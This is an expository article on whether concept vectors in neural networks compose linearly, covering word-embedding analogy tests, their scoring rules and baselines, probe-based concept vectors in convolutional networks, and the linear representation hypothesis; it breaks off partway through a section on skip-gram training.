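# Do concept vectors compose linearly? Word-embedding analogies as evidence about convolutional networks

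## Concept vectors, and four meanings of linear composition

A neural network turns every input, whether a word or a photograph, into lists of numbers. Each list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Researchers who study the insides of networks look for concept vectors, which stand for something a person can name, such as stripes, grass or the colour blue. Vectors add and subtract entry by entry, and for more than a decade researchers have asked whether adding or subtracting concept vectors also adds or subtracts the concepts.

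The best-known example comes from language. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took a language model's vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man", added the vector for "woman", and landed close to the vector for "queen":

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, consider findings of this kind a likely reason why the idea of linear structure in networks became so prominent. In 2018 a sum of the same form appeared for images. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, fitted vectors for several hundred visual concepts inside AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, and reported:

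grass + blue − green ≈ sky

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, says that the relation in the king and queen result "also holds" for concept vectors in computer-vision networks. The word and image sums are written the same way, but whether the first is evidence for the second depends on what kind of vector each one adds and what "compose linearly" means. That phrase is used for at least four claims, and a network can satisfy one of them while failing another.

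### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word, an image or a concept. Word2vec, the best-known source of word embeddings, produces them by training a small network to predict which words occur near each other. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "man" has the embedding (2, 1), "woman" (2, 3) and "king" (5, 1). The difference between two embeddings is called an offset, and the offset king − man is (3, 0). Adding it to "woman" gives (5, 3). If the model's embedding for "queen" lies near (5, 3), the four embeddings roughly form a parallelogram. The parallelogram test applies this arithmetic to any analogy "a is to b as c is to d" by computing b − a + c and checking whether d is the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

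"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out.

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies, but the offset between two vectors does not. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995 without changing the offset between them. More generally, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about constant offsets requires no notion of angle, whereas the cosines that researchers commonly offer as evidence for it do. Using cosines therefore involves choosing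 a geometry, which papers rarely state.

### Filters, activations and linear probes

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and each convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across its input. At each position, it multiplies the input values under the filter by the weights and sums the products, and most networks then set negative sums to zero. The results are the filter's activations. A filter in the first layer might have high activations wherever the image has a vertical edge. Filters in deeper layers take earlier filters' activations as input, so they can respond to more complex patterns, such as fur or wheels.

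A layer with many filters therefore outputs a grid of positions, with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the last block outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels. A researcher can turn this output into a vector in several ways. Joining all the numbers into one list gives a vector of 100,352 numbers. Averaging each channel over the grid gives 2,048 numbers and discards where things were in the image. Taking one position at a time also gives 2,048 numbers and keeps the location. Each method gives an activation space, and a "concept vector in ResNet-50" could belong to any of them.

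Researchers mostly find a concept vector with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To build a probe for stripes, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, runs them through the network, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for striped images and negative for the rest. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio's own probes predicted the classes that the network had learned in training, and in ResNet-50 the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block.

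The fitted probe is a flat boundary through activation space, with striped images on one side, and w is the vector perpendicular to it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used w as the concept vector. In their standard example, a user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trains the classifier to tell them apart. Some of their concepts needed only about 30 images from a search engine. Fong and Vedaldi's vectors for grass and sky are also probe weights, with one weight per filter.

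### Probe weights and averages of activations

A second way to get a concept vector is to average the activations of images that contain the concept and subtract the average for images that do not. The result often differs from the probe's vector.

Suppose a layer has two filters. The first filter's activation is the image's brightness, b, plus 1 if the image contains stripes. The second filter's activation is b alone. The activations are then (b, b) without stripes and (b + 1, b) with them. If striped and plain images are equally bright on average, the difference between their average activations is (1, 0), which is the effect of stripes on the two filters. The best probe for detecting stripes at any brightness has to subtract the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1). Its weight on the second filter is negative and as large as its weight on the first, even though stripes don't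 affect the second filter. Probe weights therefore describe how to detect a concept, which can differ from how the concept changes the activations.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how far the two diverge in real convolutional networks. They used images in which they could switch a concept on and off: photographs of skin lesions with timestamps pasted on, hand X-rays with the brightness turned up, and computer-generated birds with exchangeable parts. Comparing versions of an image with and without the concept gave them a "true" direction for it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on all three datasets, the difference of averages lay closer to that direction than the probe weights did, while the probe weights separated the images better. The "true" direction is itself a change in activations, so the comparison favours averages to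 some degree. Still, the result agrees with the two-filter example, and it matters for adding such vectors together.

Yao and colleagues give a more basic reason to distinguish offsets from probes. Suppose we multiply the first filter's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on them by 10. The network still computes the same function, but an offset of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), and a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to about 0.2. Both are stored as lists of the same length, but they transform differently, so comparing them depends on a choice of scale that the network's behaviour does not determine.

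A language model learns the embedding for a word such as "king" during training, so the embedding belongs with neither of these. A researcher fitted the vector for "sky" in AlexNet using labelled images, after the network had been trained.

### Four claims

"Concepts compose linearly" can mean any of the following.

1. Readout: a linear probe can detect the concept from a layer's activations.
2. Constant offset: changing one concept, with everything else held fixed, shifts the embedding by the same vector every time.
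3. Concept sums: one concept's vector is close to a short, meaningful sum of other concepts' vectors.
4. Intervention: adding the concept's vector to the activations changes what the rest of the network computes, in the way that the concept's presence in the image would.

The king and queen sum tests for a constant offset. Its four words (king, queen, man and woman) differ in rank and sex, and their vectors form a parallelogram if the step from common to royal is the same for both sexes. The grass and sky sum adds and subtracts vectors that researchers fitted separately for each concept, so it belongs under concept sums.

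### Readout

Lee and colleagues define readout precisely. For a given network, layer, concept and set of inputs, the layer represents the concept linearly if there are weights W and a constant b such that Wh + b predicts the concept with an average error below a stated tolerance.

This claim is the easiest of the four to establish and to overrate. Training a classifier on any two sets of images produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain each probe many times, typically 500, against new random images and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent across runs. Early layers of the network Inception v3 produce a few million activations per image. When there are more activations than images, a linear boundary can separate almost any labelling of the training set, so only accuracy on held-out images counts as evidence.

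A probe's good accuracy on held-out images also does not prove that the network learned the concept in training. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained convolutional network for handwritten digits. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 8% of the digits, while one on the activations of the random filters misclassified 2%. A probing result therefore needs an untrained control, which is the same measurement on a network with random weights.

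### Constant offsets and additive factorisation

Suppose images vary in colour and shape, and let z(red, square) be the embedding of a red square. An additive factorisation writes every embedding as a sum with one vector per colour and one per shape:

z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, prove that this is the same property as constant offsets, for any number of concepts. The argument for two is short. If the sum holds, then

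z(red, square) − z(blue, square) = u(red) − u(blue),

since v(square) cancels. The shape has dropped out, so the offset from blue to red is the same for squares, circles and everything else. For the other direction, start from constant offsets and pick a reference cell, say the blue circle. A red square differs from it by a change of colour and a change of shape. Because the colour offset does not depend on shape, it can be measured on circles:

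z(red, square) = z(blue, circle) + [z(red, circle) − z(blue, circle)] + [z(blue, square) − z(blue, circle)]

The first bracket depends only on the colour and the second only on the shape, which is an additive factorisation.

This works only if the grid of combinations is complete. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, but images for only six of the nine combinations, arranged so that any two colours have exactly one shape in common. Each colour or shape offset then has only one measurement, so there is no second measurement to check it against. An additive factorisation also requires the step from red to green plus the step from green to blue to equal the step from red to blue, which may not hold when each step is measured on a different shape. Collections of natural photographs are missing many combinations.

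On a complete grid, averaging recovers the vector for each concept. The mean embedding of red things minus the mean of all embeddings is the vector for red relative to the other colours. Trager and colleagues show that if no exact factorisation exists, the same averages give the best additive approximation in the least-squares sense. Probe weights have no comparable guarantee. The residual of the approximation is the interaction term, the part of "red square" that belongs to the combination and to neither concept alone.

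Additivity is a strong constraint. Ten colours and ten shapes make a hundred combinations, and in a large enough space their embeddings could point in a hundred independent directions. If the embeddings are additive, they span at most 19 dimensions, by Trager and colleagues' bound.

### Readout without constant offsets

Four points in the plane are enough to show that readout does not imply constant offsets. Let two concepts each be absent (0) or present (1), and let a network assign the combinations these embeddings:

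| First concept | Second concept | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 2) |

Two probes detect the concepts without error, one by checking whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 and the other by checking whether the second does. But the parallelogram predicts (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1) for the combination of both concepts, and its actual embedding is (3, 2). Adding the first concept shifts the embedding by (1, 0) when the second is absent and by (3, 1) when it is present. The average of these offsets, (2, 0.5), can be computed as a concept vector, but it equals neither offset. The best additive fit leaves an interaction term of plus or minus (0.5, 0.25) at every corner.

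The implication fails in the other direction too. Suppose both concepts shift the embedding by the same vector, (1, 0). The offsets are then exactly constant, but an image with only the first concept has the same embedding as an image with only the second, so no probe can distinguish them.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, also note that readable concepts need not factorise. They prove, roughly, that if probes trained on any permitted subset of combinations must classify all the others correctly, with the same probabilities whichever subset was used, then embeddings of two-valued concepts have to be additive. The four points show why. Suppose we train a probe for the first concept on the last three rows of the table and place the boundary as far from the points as possible. The boundary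 runs along the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal, and the left-out point (0, 0) lies exactly on it, so the probe cannot classify that point. Testing probes on combinations left out of training can therefore reveal a failure of additivity that does not show when they are trained on every combination.

### Concept sums

The words "short" and "meaningful" are essential to this claim. In a layer with 200 filters, any 200 linearly independent concept vectors can produce every other vector exactly if the coefficients can be chosen freely, so finding a long weighted sum that equals "sky" is not a discovery. It would be a discovery if the sum had only three terms, chosen because they make sense to a person, with coefficients of plus or minus one. Even then, "≈" means only that "sky" was closer to the sum than the other concepts on the list were, and it could still be far away.

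What counts as making sense is also less clear for images than for words. Taken literally, grass minus green plus blue is blue grass. If offsets between images of coloured things were constant, the sum should land on the embedding of a picture of blue grass. Sky instead completes the analogy "green is to grass as blue is to sky", which relates a colour to a thing that typically has it. This analogy can also be laid out as a grid, with green and blue along one side and "the colour" and "the thing" along the other. But photographs cannot fill this grid the way photographs of red and blue squares and circles fill theirs, because a colour does not turn into a lawn or a sky while everything else in the picture stays fixed. A successful grass and sky sum would therefore not show whether recolouring an object shifts its embedding by a constant vector.

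### Intervention

The remaining claim is about how the network uses a vector. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it to produce the output. Probes can show that a representation has formed, but not that the network uses it.

A layer with three filters shows how far concept sums and intervention can come apart. Let the probe weights for four concepts be:

- grass: (1, 1, 0)
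- green: (1, 0, 0)
- blue: (0, 0, 1)
- sky: (0, 1, 1)

Then grass + blue − green = (0, 1, 1), which is exactly sky. If the next layer gives zero weight to the third filter, a probe can still read blue from that filter, and the sum is still exact. But adding the blue vector to the activations changes only the third filter's activation, so the output stays the same. The reverse case is just as easy to build. If each of the four concepts has its own filter, with its own effect on the output, then adding the sky vector has the same effect as sky would, but no sum of the other three vectors is close to the sky vector.

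Kim and colleagues devised the standard test of this kind for image classifiers. They move the activations a tiny distance along a concept vector, such as the one for "striped", and compute how fast the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes. This rate is the directional derivative ∇s · v, where s is the class score as a function of the activations and v is the concept vector. Their summary measure is the share of zebra images for which the derivative is positive. The test measures sensitivity to small changes, so even when the derivative is positive, a full-sized step along the vector may have a very different effect from adding stripes to the photograph.

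The choice between probe weights and averages also matters when we intervene on the network. In the example with stripes and brightness, a step along the probe weights (1, −1) raises the first filter's output and lowers the second's, which real stripes never do. If a later layer uses the second filter to estimate the time of day, the step not only adds stripes to the representation but also shifts that estimate later into the evening. A step along the difference of averages, (1, 0), does not have this side effect.

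Most work on interventions now concerns language models, where researchers call the technique steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links steering's success to the geometry, because if a single direction encodes a concept, adding that direction gives direct control over the concept. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the effects of adding vectors are less clear where the geometry is not linear.

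### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this work appeals to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent the features of their inputs as directions in activation space. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised that wording in 2022, and Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features that a network uses. It is probably false, because some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form covers only some features, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues would replace the hypothesis with statements about one network, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs, each specifying whether it concerns formation or use. Yao and colleagues deny that there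 is a single hypothesis. They argue that constant offsets and linear readouts are claims about different mathematical objects, so evidence for one supports the other only given an explicit map between them.

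## The analogy test in word embeddings and what its scores measure

The king and queen sum illustrates the claim that a relation such as male to female shifts every word's embedding by the same offset vector. Researchers have tested this claim on tens of thousands of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to d", and the percentage for which the parallelogram test finds d became a standard score for word embeddings. A high score doesn't prove that the offset is constant, because the test can also find d when d was already the nearest word to c. For some relations, this accounts for most of the score.

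### From mammals to word2vec

The parallelogram model of analogy predates word2vec by forty years. In *A model for analogical reasoning* (1973), the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson treated concepts as points in a space and defined "A is to B as C is to D" to mean that the vector from A to B equals the vector from C to D. Any three terms then determine an ideal fourth point, B − A + C. Usually no concept lies exactly at that point, so the theory predicts that people choosing from a list of options are more likely to pick an option the nearer it is to the ideal point.

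Rumelhart and Abrahamson took their example of such a space from an experiment by Henley, who asked people to rate every pair of 30 common mammals from 0 (identical) to 10 (maximally different). She then used multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the distances between them match the ratings, to turn the ratings of all 435 pairs into a map with few dimensions. An analogy such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" can then be treated as a geometry problem on the map.

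*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) applied the same arithmetic to embeddings from a recurrent neural network language model, which processes text one word at a time. Its test, now known as the MSR set, has 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" The program had to find each answer in the whole vocabulary, so guessing would almost never succeed. The best embeddings answered almost 40% correctly, with 62% on verbs but only 24% on adjectives. The offsets also beat earlier systems on SemEval-2012 Task 2, which tests semantic relations by having the program rank given word pairs.

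Most subsequent work uses a larger test from the same year, often called the Google set. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) built it from hand-listed word pairs for 14 relations. Five are semantic, such as a country and its currency, and nine are syntactic, such as an adjective and its comparative. Combining the pairs two at a time gave 19,544 questions, 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a synonym of the right answer was marked wrong. The paper's best embeddings, which had 1,000 entries per word and were trained on six billion words of news text, scored 65.6%, with almost the same accuracy on both kinds of question. Embeddings from an earlier recurrent network scored 24.6%. Averaging the offsets from ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised the accuracy of the best models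 by about ten percentage points. We would expect this gain if each offset is the sum of a shared vector and a component specific to the pair.

The questions reuse a small set of word pairs, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A list of 68 American cities and their states generates about 2,500 questions. *SubGram* (2018), which proposes a different way to train embeddings, counts only 313 distinct word pairs in the 10,675 syntactic questions, or about 35 pairs per relation. A single word with an oddly placed vector can therefore affect dozens of questions.

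### Adding similarities and multiplying them

In the notation a : b :: c : d, the king and queen analogy is man : woman :: king : queen, and the sum is woman − man + king. The standard rule, known as 3CosAdd, returns the word x, other than a, b and c, that has the highest value of

cos(x, b − a + c).

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this rule can be stated without offsets. If all the embeddings have length 1, it picks the same word as maximising

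cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c).

The dot product x · (b − a + c) expands to x · b − x · a + x · c. The cosine also divides by the length of b − a + c, but this is the same for every candidate x, so it doesn't change the ranking. The rule gives high scores to words that are similar to "woman" and "king" and dissimilar to "man", so "queen" is an unsurprising answer.

In a sum of three similarities, one large term can outweigh the others. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", for which the additive rule returns "Mosul" instead of "Iraq". In one of their sets of vectors, Mosul's similarities to England, London and Baghdad are 0.031, 0.031 and 0.244, so its score is 0.244. Iraq's are 0.049, 0.038 and 0.206, for a score of 0.217. Iraq is more similar to England, as a country should be, but Mosul scores higher because it is more similar to Baghdad.

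Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides the similarities instead. It returns the word with the highest value of

cos(x, b) × cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001),

where the small constant prevents division by zero. Because word2vec cosines can be negative, Levy and Goldberg first rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying is like adding logarithms, so ratios between small similarities count as much as ratios between large ones. Iraq now scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236.

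They compared the two rules on word2vec embeddings and on much longer vectors built from word counts, with no neural network. Each entry in a count vector is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and one neighbouring word, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than chance predicts. They set negative values to zero. They built both kinds of vector from Wikipedia text.

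| Vectors | Rule | MSR set | Google set |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | additive | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| word2vec | multiplicative | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| word counts | additive | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| word counts | multiplicative | 56.8% | 68.2% |

With the multiplicative rule, the count vectors do about as well as word2vec, so the regularities are present in the word counts and do not depend on neural training. The table offers less support for the parallelogram, because the multiplicative rule, which does not add vectors, beats the additive rule in every comparison.

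Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that uses only the direction of the offset. It returns the word x for which x − c is closest in direction to b − a. If constant offsets explained the analogy results, this rule should succeed, but with word2vec it answered only 9.3% of the MSR questions and 14.5% of the Google questions. They attribute this to the many words that lie in the female direction from "king" without being royal. The direction is still informative. On the SemEval task, where the candidates are already related words, the direction rule scored 44.8% and the additive rule 38.5%.

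### Why the input words have to be excluded

Both scoring rules exclude the three words in the question, and the scores depend heavily on this exclusion. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the additive rule on the Google set with every word allowed. The word nearest to b − a + c was c itself ("king" in man : woman :: king) in 93% of cases and b ("woman") in another 5%. Adding the offset b − a usually doesn't move the result far enough from c for any other word to be closer.

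Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out the condition for escaping c. For embeddings of length 1, the sum is closer to d than to c only if

(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d).

The left side measures how well the two offsets agree. It must exceed the right side, which equals half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition therefore requires the cosine between them to exceed 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the word2vec embeddings that Fournier and colleagues tested, the average cosine between offsets was 0.295 for grammatical inflections, the most regular type of relation, and lower for every other type.

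Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the sum stays near c because offsets are typically small. Fournier and colleagues correct this explanation. They report that offsets are about as long as the word embeddings themselves, so the sum moves far from c, but not towards any other word in particular.

Excluding the input words is partly defensible, since a person who understood the question wouldn't answer "king" either. Linzen grants this but points out that the program's success is then no longer evidence about the geometry, because a built-in heuristic supplies part of the answer. The exclusion also rules out some correct answers. In an example from Rogers and colleagues, a program completing "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" cannot return "white".

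The problem is more serious when researchers use analogies to look for social bias. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program cannot return "doctor", even if that is the word closest to the sum. It has to return another word, which a reader may take as evidence of a stereotype in the embeddings. In a 2020 paper whose title includes "Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor", Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot argued that the test is inadequate for studying bias.

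### Baselines that drop part of the sum

Excluding c leaves its neighbours as possible answers, and d is often one of them. To find out how much of the score this explains, Linzen compared the additive rule with simpler rules that also exclude the inputs. One omits a and returns the word nearest to b + c. Another omits the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of c, so its answer for "king" doesn't depend on "man" or "woman". In word2vec embeddings trained with a window of five words on each side, the overall results were roughly as follows.

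| Rule | Finds the word nearest to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | b − a + c | 60% |
| Ignore a | b + c | 31% |
| Nearest neighbour | c | 24% |

The additive rule beat the baselines on all 14 relations, so the offset contributes something, but how much depends on the relation. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was correct 70% of the time, because the word closest to a singular noun tends to be its plural. When Linzen subtracted the offset instead of adding it, he still got 45% of the plurals right. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence that pluralising a noun shifts its embedding by a constant vector. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, however.

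Linzen also reversed the questions. If a relation such as "boy is to girl" has a constant offset, then "girl is to boy" has the same offset with the opposite sign, and accuracy should not change. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. The sharpest drop was for American cities, from 69% when the answer was the state to 17% when it was the city. Many cities share a state, so their offsets to it can hardly all be equal, but accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and their countries, which match one to one. Across relations, the change in the additive rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour baseline, which does not use the offset.

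Embeddings with lower raw scores can even provide better evidence for constant offsets. Linzen tested three sets of word2vec embeddings that differed only in their context windows. The set with the narrowest window had the lowest accuracy, at 53%, but provided the best evidence because it had the largest margin over the nearest-neighbour baseline, at 42 points.

The algebra that Fournier and colleagues give shows where these points come from. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

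(b − a + c) · d = c · d + (b − a) · (d − c) + (b − a) · c.

The first term measures how similar c and d are. The second measures how well the two offsets agree, and it is the only term that concerns constant offsets. The third is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one is chosen. When Fournier and colleagues averaged the terms for each of 40 relations, the second was always positive but almost always smaller than the first.

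### Which relations succeed

Accuracy varies widely between relations. With the multiplicative rule and word2vec, Levy and Goldberg got 91% of the questions about common capitals right and 86% of those about comparatives, but only 24% of those about adjectives and their adverbs and 15% of those about currencies. Wrong answers given at least ten times for the same relation made up 39% of all the errors with word2vec. For example, "Fresno" was the wrong answer to 82 of the questions about cities and states.

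The Google set also makes embeddings look better than they are, because its relations are easy. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), from 2016, is more balanced, with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each, spread evenly over four types. In Fournier and colleagues' tests, word2vec did well on only one type. The last column gives the accuracy when the program may also return the input words.

| Type of relation | Example | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
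|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| Word formation | home : homeless | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 6.3% | 0.6% |

World knowledge is the only type whose score did not fall when the input words were allowed as answers. It includes relations such as the colours of things and the languages of countries, where many pairs share an answer. When the two pairs in a question share an answer, the correct answer is also an input, so allowing the inputs probably gains about as many points as it loses.

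Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy on BATS falls as the words in a question lie further apart in the embedding. Inflected forms of a word occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are close together and accuracy on them is high. No embedding can place related words close together for every relation, because each word stands in hundreds of relations and can't be near all its partners. On this view, the score mostly depends on whether the test uses relations whose words the embedding places close together.

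Distance cannot explain every failure, however. Rogers and colleagues kept the question "marry is to what?" fixed, with "remarry" as the correct answer, and varied the example pair. "Apply is to reapply" gave "remarry". The other nine pairs they list gave wrong answers, such as "fiancée" for "acquire is to reacquire", "eloped" for "engage is to reengage", and "marrying" for "adjust is to readjust". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the difference must lie in the offsets. Even "re-", a prefix with about as regular a meaning as any in English, did not produce a constant offset.

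A low score also does not show that the embedding lacks the relation. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, recovered relations that the offset misses by using a method that learns from many example pairs. For man : woman :: king, it trains a classifier to recognise words like "woman", "sister" and "wife", then looks for a word that the classifier accepts and that is also close to "king". When Rogers and colleagues ran this method on BATS, it was much more accurate than the additive rule, and allowing it to return the input words did not reduce its accuracy. Like the additive rule, it was more accurate when c and d were close. In the terms used for concept vectors, some relations can be read out from the embeddings even though they are not constant offsets.

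### Measuring the offsets directly

Critics of the test left open whether the offsets themselves were regular. Fournier and colleagues set out to measure this without searching for a nearest word. For each relation in BATS, they computed the offset for each word pair and averaged the cosines between all the offsets. Perfectly parallel offsets would average 1, and random word pairs average 0.

A positive average does not show that the embeddings encode which capital belongs to which country, a point that Fournier and colleagues trace to Natalie Schluter's 2018 critique of the test. Training may place country names in one region of the space and capitals in another simply because each group occurs in its own kind of context. Every offset from a country to a capital then points roughly the same way, including the offset from France to Beijing.

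The control is to shuffle the pairs. Fournier and colleagues kept the first words in place, reassigned the second words at random within the relation, and computed the cosines again. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets have a higher cosine than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that the true pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that true offsets are always more parallel. The results for word2vec were:

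| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The inflections pass this test convincingly. For world knowledge, most of the parallelism remains after the shuffle, so it comes mainly from the separation between regions. When Fournier and colleagues built false relations by pairing words from two different world-knowledge categories, the average cosine rose to 0.260, higher than for the true pairs. The evidence for a constant offset is therefore thin for this type of relation, which includes the textbook example of France and Paris.

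Even for inflections, the offsets are not constant. Their average cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. For offsets of length 1, the average cosine is also roughly the fraction of their squared length that a single shared vector can account for. This fraction is about 30% for inflections and 3% for relations of word meaning, and the rest differs from pair to pair.

The two kinds of measurement can also rank embeddings differently. Numberbatch, a set of embeddings that draws on an external knowledge base, had the highest pairing consistency for all four types, including 0.924 for inflections. On the standard test it scored 36% on inflections, about half of word2vec's score. Fournier and colleagues concluded that word embeddings do encode linguistic regularities and that researchers should stop using the analogy test to measure them. The shuffle needs only pairs of vectors,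 so it would work equally well on vectors for image concepts. Despite the recommendation to stop using the standard test, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, still calls analogies a popular benchmark for word embeddings, while repeating the objections of Linzen and of Rogers and colleagues.

### People's own analogies

Rumelhart and Abrahamson had proposed the parallelogram as a theory of human reasoning, and it has had a mixed record there too. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths compared it with simpler explanations, using 846 unfinished analogies that people completed in their own words. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, including Griffiths, reanalysed the 26,265 answers in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026).

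Researchers have compared three rules for predicting the word people write to complete "a is to b as c is to ...". Each rule ranks the 2.2 million words in GloVe, a set of word embeddings based on how often words occur together. The parallelogram rule ranks words by their closeness to b − a + c. The second rule ranks them by similarity to c alone. The third uses similarity to c if a is closer to b than to c, and similarity to b otherwise. Peterson and colleagues found that the parallelogram rule predicted the most popular answers well, but that the two similarity rules fitted the full range of answers better. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, 78% of people's answers fell in the top 0.1% of the parallelogram rule's ranking, compared with 84% for similarity to c.

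One explanation is that the parallelogram is a poor theory of analogy. Liu and colleagues suggest another, that people recognise good analogies but often produce poor ones because they rush or can't think of the right word. To distinguish between the two, the team gave the same 846 problems to six large language models, 40 times each, and asked 390 people to rate completed analogies. The ratings measured, on a seven-point scale, how similar the relation between c and d was to the relation between a and b.

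Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people did, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The advantage came from people's long tail of weak answers, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side. The models' advantage was larger where their answers formed better parallelograms in GloVe than people's answers did. It was no larger, and if anything smaller, where their answers were more similar to c than people's were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, even if it does not describe how people come up with one.

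The parallelogram still predicted which answers appear less well than similarity to c, which had the better average rank for both language models and people. This weakens the idea that haste explains the human result. Liu and colleagues reply that average rank is misleading, because the worst-ranked 1% of people's answers accounts for half of the parallelogram's average. Among the top few dozen candidates, the parallelogram did better than similarity to c.

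They also trained a transformation of the GloVe embeddings to make parallelograms more exact, using about 123,000 analogies built from word pairs that did not appear in the test. The share of people's answers that the parallelogram rule ranked first rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. The correlation between closeness to the parallelogram's prediction and people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

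All of this geometry was measured in GloVe, not in the language models that wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues also measured how well parallelograms in the activations of the four models with public weights predicted the ratings. The standardised effect was 0.193 in GloVe, 0.094 in the best of the four models, and about 0.04 or less in the others. The models' answers fit parallelograms in GloVe, but there is little sign that the models produced them by adding offsets in their own activations.

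## Why word embeddings have linear analogies

Word2vec trains only on pairs of words that occur near each other, not on analogies, yet its embeddings have partly parallel offsets for some relations, especially grammatical inflections. Researchers who have proposed explanations since 2014 agree that the parallel offsets come from regularities in how often words co-occur, which training carries over into the embeddings. They disagree about why text has these regularities and what else must hold for vector arithmetic to solve analogies.

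### How word2vec learns from co-occurrence

Most theories analyse the version of word2vec called skip-gram with negative sampling. It gives every word two vectors, a word vector for when the word is the current target and a context vector for when it is a neighbour of the target. Training goes through the text one target at a time. Suppose the target is "queen" and "crown" occurs within a few words of it. An update then raises the dot product of the word vector for "queen" and the context vector for "crown". It also draws k random words, such as "gearbox", and lowers the dot product of "queen" with each of their context vectors. For a word vector w, the context vector c of a real neighbour and the context vectors c′ of random words, the updates increase

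log σ(w · c) + k × (average of log σ(−w · c′)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. In effect, the network learns to guess whether a pair of words came from the text or from the random draw. After training, researchers usually discard the context vectors and keep the word vectors as the embeddings.

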